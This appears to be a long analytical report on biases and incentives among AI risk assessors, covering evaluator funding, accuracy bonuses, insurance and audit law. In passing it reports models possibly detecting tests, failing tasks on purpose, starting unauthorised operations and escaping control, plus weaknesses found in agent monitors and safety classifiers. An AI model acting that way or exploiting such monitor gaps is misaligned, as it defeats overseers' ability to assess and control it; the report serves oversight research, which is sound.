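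Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, generally asks for a fair market fee. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, and other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its non-profit parent to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It has raised money from investors to build products that monitor AI agents, and it still evaluates developers' models.

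METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a looser policy that allowed donations from the companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. The stricter policy does not seem to have left METR short of money, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

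Governments pay for the remaining assessors. The UK AI Security Institute exists to give governments evidence about the safety of frontier systems, as its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. Both tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The American centre had one week to assess the model's hacking abilities.

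### Reasons to want either answer

A developer that finds its model safe can release it and earn money, while one that finds it dangerous faces delays and expensive safeguards. A developer's staff depend on it for their salaries, and some will own shares in it. They also have the same fear as an engineer assessing a dam above their own home, because anyone who concludes that a model could contribute to a catastrophe has to live with that possibility.

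An outside assessor whose fee does not depend on the result may still want the next contract. The agents who valued a company for a buyer or seller favoured their own side even when they were paid a flat fee. An assessor who refuses fees does not have this motive, but still needs access to the models, which the developers control.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good working relationships with AI companies affected its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have left silently before agreeing to the release of its private information. METR writes that its need for good relationships influenced this arrangement and some smaller decisions. It challenged redactions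 only when it had a fairly strong reason to, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

These were conscious decisions about what to publish, so they are not wishful thinking. METR also stands by its conclusions, including the unflattering finding that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations. But a wish to keep good relations could also affect what assessors believe, and they could not disclose this influence if they had not noticed it.

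Other motives push assessors towards judging a model dangerous. METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and Apollo's mission is to reduce extreme risks from them, so many of the people who join either organisation probably expect to find danger. Some of their funders do too. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The grant was for general support, and there is no sign that it depended on any finding, but a run of reassuring results could make such work look less urgent. Apollo's monitoring products will also sell better if customers think AI agents misbehave. Finally, assessors are more likely to make their names by catching a model in a deception than by reporting that nothing happened.

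Developers' staff may hope both that a new model is very capable, because they built it and will sell it, and that it falls just short of the ability that would require stronger safeguards.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that writing one is an example of motivated reasoning, because the developer's goal may be to demonstrate safety rather than to find out whether the system is safe. This argument is based on general psychology, not on measurements of AI developers. Some of what the writers do is also open advocacy, since they know which conclusion they are defending. But the debaters and law students in earlier experiments came to believe the side they had to argue, and the writers of a safety case may too.

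### Where a larger bonus might help

On the cost-and-comfort view, larger rewards for accuracy would reduce these assessors' wishful thinking wherever the reward could depend on the truth, and most where the evidence is weak. On the intermediate view, they would reduce it only where more work can make the evidence clearer. If the consequences of error don't affect self-deception, larger rewards would not reduce wishful thinking at all. The table applies the first two predictions to five kinds of judgement.

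| Judgement | What more work can establish | Cost-and-comfort view | Intermediate view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a model scores on a test | The score, almost exactly | Small fall | Small fall, since there is little bias to remove |
| Whether a failure shows inability or a weak test | That the model is able, if it is | Moderate fall | Largest fall |
| Whether a model acts differently because it detects a test | Little, with present tools | Large fall, if the truth will come out | Little or no fall |
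| Whether safeguards are good enough | That they have holes, if they do | Moderate fall | A fall where there are holes to find |
| How likely a rare catastrophe is | Little, except about its separate causes | Almost no fall, since the bonus barely depends on the answer | Little or no fall |

The two views differ most clearly about models that detect when they are being tested. According to the cost-and-comfort view, paying for accuracy can help most here because the evidence is weak, but extra effort does little to improve that evidence.

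### Test scores

The system card for Opus 4.6, the document of test results published with the model, includes several scores close to a limit. In one test, Anthropic gave the model 45 hard problems from real software projects. The limit was half, or 22.5, and the model solved an average of 21.24 over ten runs. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, chance would typically move a ten-run average by at most one problem, and a hundred-run average by about a third of a problem. An assessor who doubted the result could therefore settle it by running the test more times.

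Checking the transcripts helps too. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test on speeding up code. An assessor who looked only at the scores would have missed this.

A precise score can stop being informative as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 93% of a set of public hacking puzzles at the first attempt, and Anthropic concluded that the puzzles were now too easy to measure further progress. The company had also decided that a score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks would rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, so the test could not rule it out. According to a summary in *Autonomy Threat Models*, Claude Mythos Preview, the next model for which the question arose, beat the best human performance on every automated research task in Anthropic's set. Repeating such tests would give a more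 exact score but would not show how close a model is to the dangerous capability. Assessors therefore have to rely more on judgements that a score cannot settle.

### Inability or a weak test

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the assessor did not give it suitable tools. In Anthropic's test on speeding up code, Opus 4.6 made the code up to 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, it made the code up to 427 times faster.

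Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold improvement represents about 8 hours of an expert's work, and a 300-fold improvement about 40 hours. An assessor using only the standard scaffold would have placed the model just below 8 hours, while the experimental scaffold put it well beyond 40. Anyone who hoped for a low result could have stopped after the standard test and sincerely reported it. Anthropic kept testing, published the higher figure and took it as a sign that existing tools were holding the model back.

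On the intermediate view, a bonus is most likely to help here, because the assessor has something useful to try and might otherwise not bother, like the participants who counted dots only when the prize was large. However, the extra work can prove only that a model can do a task. If a tenth scaffold fails, an eleventh might still succeed, so there is always some room for wishful thinking when an assessor reports that a model can't do it.

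### A threshold settled by asking staff

Anthropic's automated tests were nearly saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. It asked 16 technical employees whether this would probably be possible within three months, given better tools. Eleven said it was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible.

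Anthropic then contacted all five who had not said "unlikely", because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The result in the system card's summary is 0 of 16.

The inconsistencies were a good reason to ask, but Anthropic did not ask the eleven people with reassuring answers the same question. If one of them had misread the threshold in the other direction, nobody would have found out. An engineer who repeats only the alarming readings introduces the same kind of bias, even if every repeat is done honestly.

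METR examined the survey as part of an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which used the result to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. One of the five employees had never directly said that the model fell short, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". In a version that anticipated a correction, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) described other problems:

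- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 1% had to give the same reply.
- A heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a low estimate.
- Staff might feel more pressure to play down the risk in a follow-up conversation than in a survey, although METR had no reason to think that the pressure here was strong.

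METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but METR published it without redactions.

Anthropic had called its case weaker than for any earlier model, and as a precaution it prepared a report on whether the model might sabotage its work. A company that only wanted a convenient answer would have had little reason to do either. The procedure would have done little to stop wishful thinking, but the episode does not establish that wishful thinking affected the result.

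More thought would probably not have made the employees' answers much better. Their estimates of how much the model increased their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, so people seem to judge this poorly even after using the tools. A bonus for accuracy would help only if it led a developer to measure the work, for example by allowing the model on some randomly chosen tasks and forbidding it on others.

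The question matters more now than it did in February. Under Anthropic's later policy, doubling the pace of AI progress through automation crosses the threshold. By August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Some ambiguity comes from how a threshold is defined rather than from the evidence. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it did not cross the company's threshold for creating new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. The company described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Two assessors could agree about everything the model can do and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold, and a more precise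 definition would do more to resolve that disagreement than paying them for accuracy.

### Models that may recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test only because it has detected the test. It may also fail a dangerous task on purpose. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an older model read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. This check can detect such behaviour only if the transcripts show signs of it.

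Bad behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its models would act against human wishes, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Suppose a model in such a test is told that a company is simulated, and breaks into it despite signs that it is real.

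A hopeful assessor could conclude that the model thought nothing real was at stake and would have behaved better otherwise, while a worried one could conclude that it would have done the same thing anyway. Repeating the test a thousand times would not show who was right, because the model's belief about its situation would stay the same.

A bonus could pay for better-designed tests, but the assessor may lack the means to carry them out. Apollo Research reports that its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. It also argues that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators who work inside the developer with the same access as its employees. If so, an outside assessor with a large bonus but ordinary access would mostly collect a larger number of ambiguous transcripts.

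### Whether the safeguards are good enough

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be more serious than before, though still no higher than "low". The earlier judgement had been wrong about the classifiers, and a search could have revealed the gap.

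Deliberate attacks can reveal such gaps quickly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks on OpenAI's system and also found several.

It is harder to establish that no gap remains. Suppose an assessor thinks a safeguard has a 50% chance of having a serious gap, and that a search would find the gap 80% of the time if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a gap falls to 17%. If a second, equally good search using unrelated methods also finds nothing, the chance falls to 4%. Repeating the original search might leave it at 17%, because the same methods could miss the same gap.

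More effort can therefore reduce the ambiguity if assessors use it to try new kinds of attack. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" as a common flaw in safety arguments. A failed search is some evidence of safety, as the example shows, but a hopeful assessor may give it too much weight or stop searching after the first one. On the intermediate view, a bonus would correct false confidence in safeguards with holes that people know how to find, but would have less effect on confidence about attacks that no one has yet invented.

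### The chance of a rare catastrophe

In the September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low". No such catastrophe had occurred, and there is no set of similar cases from which to calculate a rate. Even the wording can be wrong, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its June system card from "low" to "very low" to match the more detailed section.

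A scoring rule would barely penalise a false estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, as with the rare failure of a dam. If the evidence supports a 1% chance of catastrophe and an assessor reports 0.1%, the error would cost only £81 on average under the quadratic rule, even with a maximum bonus of £1 million. After a catastrophe, there might also be no one left to pay the bonus. The cost-and-comfort view therefore predicts almost as much wishful thinking with the bonus as without it, on a question where people have the most to fear.

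Assessors can clarify part of a risk question by splitting it up. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked separately whether AI agents had the means to escape control, whether they might try, and whether existing safeguards would give them an opportunity. Assessors can learn about the means by testing capabilities, and about the opportunity by attacking the safeguards. Whether a model would try is much harder to test, because it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

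Suppose the chance of means is 50%, of an attempt 2% and of an opportunity 10%, each given the ones before it. The overall chance is then 0.1%. If an assessor judges the means and the opportunity perfectly but wishfully puts the chance of an attempt at 0.5%, the overall estimate falls to a quarter of what it should be. Paying for accuracy about the parts that can be checked would not prevent this, and the bias might even move to the part that can't be checked, as it seemed to for Drobner's students.

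### From seconds to months

The main difficulty in applying the laboratory results to AI is that the laboratory judgements were much faster. Engelmann and colleagues' participants judged each pattern in seconds. METR's review of the February report took seven weeks from the official start to the finished versions, during which METR exchanged drafts and objections with Anthropic. The August report is 186 pages long. A bias that affects quick judgements might not survive so much rereading and criticism. If it doesn't, assessors may have little wishful thinking left for an accuracy bonus to correct.

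Long assessments also create opportunities for bias that a glance does not. A team can choose which tests to run and when to stop, and it has months to build a justification that would satisfy a dispassionate reader. Working in a team does not necessarily help. Pooling ten people's views tends to cancel out their unrelated mistakes, but not the effect of a shared hope that their employer's model is safe.

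Evidence from slower settings makes it unlikely that more time alone would remove wishful thinking. Football fans stayed too hopeful for a whole season, and people waiting four weeks for their test rank still gave less weight to bad news. But neither group was doing expert work in a team. The Gujarat auditors were, but they had mostly been misreporting rather than deceiving themselves. The size of any bias among AI assessors is therefore unknown, and even its direction could vary between organisations.

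The link between ambiguity and bias is the laboratory finding most likely to carry over to judgements about AI, because it appeared in several kinds of task. The evidence that a bonus helps was fragile. We can therefore predict which AI judgements are most open to wishful thinking more safely than we can predict how paying for accuracy would affect it.

A long assessment also includes many quick decisions, such as whether to reread an odd transcript or follow up on a surprising answer. These decisions are closer to the laboratory tasks, and they can matter a great deal. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the decision about whom to contact again changed the reported result from five of 16 employees to none.

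## Three ways to pay for AI risk assessments

Some proposals for making AI risk assessments more honest would pay assessors for being right. Others would stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors, so that assessors have less reason to wish for a favorable result. Still others would make the evidence clearer, to leave less room for wishful thinking. Only the first approach depends on rewards for accuracy reducing wishful thinking, an effect that is disputed.

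### Scoring estimates of a rare catastrophe

The quadratic rule barely penalises false estimates of rare events. If the true risk of a catastrophe within a year is 1% and the assessor reports 0.1%, the average loss on a $100,000 scale is about $8.

A logarithmic rule penalises this error more heavily. It pays according to the natural logarithm of the probability that the assessor gave to whatever then happens. The average loss from the same false report is

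0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

in natural-log units. If each unit is worth $100,000, that comes to about $1,400. The table shows both rules when the true risk is 1%.

| Stated risk | Average loss, quadratic rule | Average loss, logarithmic rule | Deduction after a catastrophe, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $0 | $461,000 |
| 0.1% | $8 | $1,400 | $691,000 |
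| 0.0001% | $10 | $8,200 | $1,382,000 |
| 0% | $10 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The last column shows the drawback of the logarithmic rule. It relies on enormous deductions after a catastrophe, and few assessors could pay them. Suppose the assessor can lose at most $500,000. An honest report of 1% then costs $5,600 on average, because it also brings a small deduction in every year without a catastrophe. A report of zero costs only $5,000 on average, so the assessor does best by giving the most dangerous answer. The client could instead forbid reports below 0.1% and shrink the scale until the largest deduction is $100,000. An honest report would again cost the least, but reporting 0.1% instead of 1% would cost only about $200 more on average.

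Scoring rules work much better for likelier events. If an outside team has a 40% chance of breaking a safeguard within three weeks and the assessor says 20%, understating the risk costs the assessor $4,000 on average under the quadratic rule with the same $100,000 scale. But as with forecasts of a widening crack, an assessor who is realistic about the next attack may still be too optimistic about its consequences.

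### When explaining the bonus distorts the answer

A payment rule can also change what people report in ways its designers did not intend. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a version of the quadratic rule. Like the rule in the shock experiment, it pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, which was $8 in this study.

Students in Pittsburgh read the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 3 in 10. They then had to say how likely it was that the urn was red, so the right answer was the number they had just read. One group of about 60 could see exactly how each possible answer would affect their chances of winning, and they answered wrongly 41.5% of the time. Another group of 60 were told only that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning, and they answered wrongly 21.7% of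 the time. When the true chance was not 50%, the error rates were 52.8% and 20.3%.

In the group that saw the details, wrong answers tended to err towards 50%. Someone who is 99% sure of red but says 89% raises their chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it is red. This reduces their overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but it can look attractive. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced the errors, but they stayed above the level of the group without details.

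The same temptation would push an AI assessor who believes the risk of catastrophe is 1% to report a higher figure. This would add a second error in the opposite direction to wishful thinking rather than correct it, and nobody could tell how much of each error remained. In a further experiment, Danz and colleagues repeated earlier research that had found men to be more overconfident than women. The difference appeared when participants did not see the payment details and vanished from their reports when they did. A bonus could likewise remove the signs of wishful thinking from assessors' reports without changing what they believe.

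*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the pull towards 50% by reanalysing the original data. This supports the calculations but does not show that other people would behave the same way. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review, concludes more broadly that the most popular payment rules discourage truthful reports. The urn task included no chances below 20%, and professional assessors may understand such rules better than students do.

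One precaution is to tell assessors that honesty pays best and give them the formula only if they ask. Only one of the 60 students in the group without details asked for it. But a professional assessor would probably want to read the formula before signing a contract.

### Bounties and insurance

A bounty pays someone for finding a danger that others have missed or hidden. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests bounties for whistleblowers as one way to discover whether a developer has withheld information. A developer or government could also pay outside teams for each serious gap they find in a safeguard that an assessor has approved.

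Suppose the bounty is $100,000, the chance of a gap is 50%, and a search finds a gap 80% of the time if one exists. The first search is worth $40,000 on average. If it finds nothing, a second search using unrelated methods is worth about $13,000, and if that also finds nothing, a third is worth about $3,000. The bounty therefore attracts the most effort while a gap is still likely. The experiments also suggest that pay is most likely to help here, because the searchers know what to try and can prove they have succeeded.

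But a bounty pays only for bad news, so an assessor who could earn it would have a new directional motive, this time to find danger. It is safer to pay the bounty to another team and have someone else judge which findings are serious.

Insurance attaches much larger sums to an estimate. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verifiers whom developers select and pay have a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. If an insurer sells $1 billion of cover for $1 million because it believes the yearly risk is 0.1%, and the true risk is 1%, it loses $9 million a year on average. The loss is proportional to the error rather than to its square, so small errors about rare events cost far more than under the quadratic rule. Even with only $100,000 of cover,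 the same mistake would cost $900, compared with $8 under that rule.

An insurer might also pay for safety work that benefits everyone. The Institute for Law & AI, which republished the essay, compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains from it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related plan in which developers would share liability for each other's catastrophes, which would give them a reason to monitor their rivals. They might also insure one another through a jointly owned company.

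The evidence on high stakes is less encouraging. Mortgage managers had their own homes at risk and still did not see the housing crash coming. An insurer that underprices a 1% annual risk has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time the policy looks profitable. Competition could make underpricing worse. If five insurers make honest but imperfect estimates, a developer will tend to buy from the one with the lowest estimate, so the winning price would be too low on average even if nobody engaged in wishful thinking.

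Insurers may also refuse to take part. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns of a wave of policies that exclude AI and says insurers lack the data on past losses they need to set prices. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and a government backstop for catastrophic losses. A backstop might persuade insurers to offer cover, but it would remove their reason to judge the largest losses accurately, because taxpayers would bear those losses.

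The best argument for insurance may be that insurers can demand better evidence. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage says they could require an independent audit before covering a developer. His institute, AVERI, promotes such audits and has received a donation from an AI insurance company.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

A developer that picks its own assessor can influence the result without offering a bribe. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on an audit's findings, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, people to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and auditors to avoid relying too heavily on one client.

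That last rule is hard to apply to AI. In other industries, an auditor can usually get no more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees from one client. There are few frontier developers, and even an auditor with six equally large clients would get almost 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could also take work from other companies.

A common fund would break the financial link between developers and their assessors more completely. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them so that no team worked with one developer for too long, and give them a protected way to report interference.

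The pollution audits in Gujarat support this approach, though that reform mostly stopped deliberate misreporting. Sincere bias persisted among agents on a flat fee. To limit it, assessors should think of themselves as working for the fund, not for the developer whose model they are testing. The fund could reinforce this by never asking developers whether they were satisfied with an assessor.

A fund would leave assessors with other motives. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it but suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum bring the founders together and provide the initial funding. Assessors might then feel less pressure to please any one company but still hope not to alarm the industry as a whole. They may also want to work for a developer one day. Kahn notes that people with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

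Government evaluators depend least on developers for money. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. But a government may also want a reassuring answer, for example to attract AI investment. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or business customers. They find little evidence on how well any of these arrangements works and do not recommend one, but they call for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

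### What the law says about choosing an assessor

The main rules on outside assessment still leave the choice to the developer.

| Rule | Outside assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluation of models that pose systemic risks | Developer | Applies to developers that sign |
| Illinois | Yearly audit of compliance | Developer | Signed in July 2026, audits start in 2028 |
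| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Yearly audit of compliance, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers | Developer, from licensed verifiers for the continuing assessment | Before a House committee |
| Connecticut | Voluntary verification | Developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 |
| California and New York | No audit requirement | Not applicable | Enacted |

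*European Union Publishes Its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Code kept its external evaluation rule despite discussions about removing it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but doing so makes it easier for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

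As of July 2026, Illinois had the only American AI law that required third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). A developer that fails to get its yearly audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The text that the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*) lets the developer hire and pay the auditor, but it forbids either from having a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the results. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but the auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, including its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

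The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require some AI developers to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. This requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, both measured over three years. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no chance to soften it first. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

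That last rule is a lopsided accuracy incentive, because a verifier can protect its licence by warning of every conceivable weakness but risks losing it by giving a clear and mostly correct judgement. Developers could respond by hiring the verifier that warns least, which might partly offset the pressure to over-warn, but nothing ensures that the resulting assessments would be accurate.

The bill would also override state audit laws such as the one in Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

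### Making the evidence clearer

Assessors can reduce ambiguity by writing down before testing what result would count as dangerous. Connecticut's pilot would require this of verifiers. Applicants must define an acceptable level of risk, choose measurements and set target values for them, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). If Anthropic had decided beforehand how to handle inconsistent answers in its staff survey, it would have had less freedom to follow up only the alarming ones.

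Fixed thresholds can miss dangers that no one foresaw, and developers can train models to do well on tests they know about. Assessors can reduce the second problem by publishing the threshold but keeping the test questions secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just checking the developer's, because many companies make vague claims about their safeguards and set very high limits for unacceptable risk.

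Deeper access can let assessors observe what they would otherwise have to guess. An assessor who can use a version of the model without its safeguards can learn what the model would do if those safeguards failed. Internal activity, training records and interviews with staff may help explain odd behaviour that transcripts leave unexplained. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Today's best practice is at the first level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

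The obstacle to deep access is security, because any outsider who has it could leak or steal something valuable. To reduce the risk, auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried a system that protects the model from the auditor and the test from the developer, though only with small models that were not in commercial use. But strict precautions can defeat the purpose of the audit. For example, the Illinois text allows a developer to restrict note-taking and copying, and an auditor who has to rely on memory is more prone to wishful thinking.

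A second team can repeat some of the work, as engineers did in Gujarat. Repeating a fifth of the tests would add roughly a fifth to the cost of testing. Finding people to do this is harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluations in specialised non-profits and government institutes. The second team should use different methods and record its judgement before it sees the first team's.

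Keeping assessors unaware of the result a client wants is common sense but hard to do, since everyone knows that a developer hopes its model is safe. Parts of an assessment are easier to blind. A third party could remove the names from transcripts and mix a new model's transcripts with those of older models and rival companies' models. Assessors would then judge a suspicious answer without knowing whose release depended on it, though some might still recognise a model from its style.

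### Where the proposals help or hinder each other

Paying assessors for accuracy requires a trustworthy answer to compare their judgement with. A second team can provide one within weeks by repeating the assessment, so a fund that pays the second team can also pay the first a bonus for agreeing with it. But if the developer chose the second team, the bonus would reward agreement with another assessor who had the same reason to be hopeful. An accuracy bonus therefore works best once the developer no longer chooses either team.

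Independence can conflict with access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so an assessor who publishes an awkward finding may lose access to the next model. A fund does not solve this, because a developer could still give an assessor who is willing to publish such findings a slow connection, a short deadline and no answers to questions. The assessor would be more independent but have more ambiguous evidence, so the judgement might be no less biased than before.

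A legal right of access would remove much of this conflict. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers timely access to records, staff and systems, and require them to describe any important limits on what they saw. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer, as financial auditors do. Where neither rule applies, a fund could at least publish how long each developer took to answer requests.

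Insurance creates another conflict, because a developer that shows its insurer a worrying test result may have to pay more for cover, and so has a reason not to run the test. Deep access also makes it almost impossible to hide from assessors whose model they are examining. To deal with this, one group could collect evidence inside the company and another could judge it after the names have been removed.

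### An experiment to separate the effects

A field experiment could test the three approaches separately, which the Gujarat trial could not do. Researchers could use open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they would not need a developer's cooperation. They would prepare packages, each containing a model, its safeguards and a company's claim that the safeguards prevent a certain kind of misuse. They would plant a serious gap in a randomly chosen half of the packages. Assessors would know that half had gaps, but not which ones.

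Each assessor would judge one package under each of the eight combinations of the following conditions, in random order.

| What varies | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for accuracy | Flat fee | Flat fee and a large bonus for an accurate estimate |
| Who hires | The company making the claim, which also awards the next contract | A fund that assigns assessors at random |
| Evidence | A fixed file of transcripts | Freedom to run new attacks |

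The researchers would mainly measure each assessor's private estimate of the chance of a gap, which the company would never see. Unbiased estimates should average 50% across the packages. If they averaged 38% when the company hired the assessors and 48% when the fund did, the company's influence would account for 10 points of wishful thinking. Assessors would also write a report for whoever hired them, and any difference between the report and the private estimate would suggest deliberate shading. In light of the urn experiment, the researchers should tell assessors that honest estimates pay best, but should not show them the odds for every answer.

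On the cost-and-comfort view, the bonus should reduce the 10-point gap whichever kind of evidence assessors have. On the intermediate view, it should reduce the gap only when assessors can run new attacks. If self-deception does not depend on how much an error costs the assessor, the bonus might make reports to the company more honest but would leave the gap in private estimates unchanged.

The number of assessors needed depends on which of these questions the researchers want to answer. Suppose estimates typically vary by 30 points and a tenth of that variance comes from lasting differences between assessors. The researchers would then need about 32 assessors to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 510 to detect whether the bonus halves the gap, and about 2,000 to show that it does so only when assessors can run new attacks.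 That last figure is several times the number of specialists in the field.

A first trial could therefore let all assessors run new attacks and vary only the bonus and who hires them. If each judged 16 packages instead of eight, about 255 assessors would be enough to detect a halving of the gap, and the researchers could recruit cybersecurity testers as well as AI specialists. At one day per package and $1,000 a day, the assessors' time would cost about $4 million, less than half of the smallest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie proposed for a single leading company.
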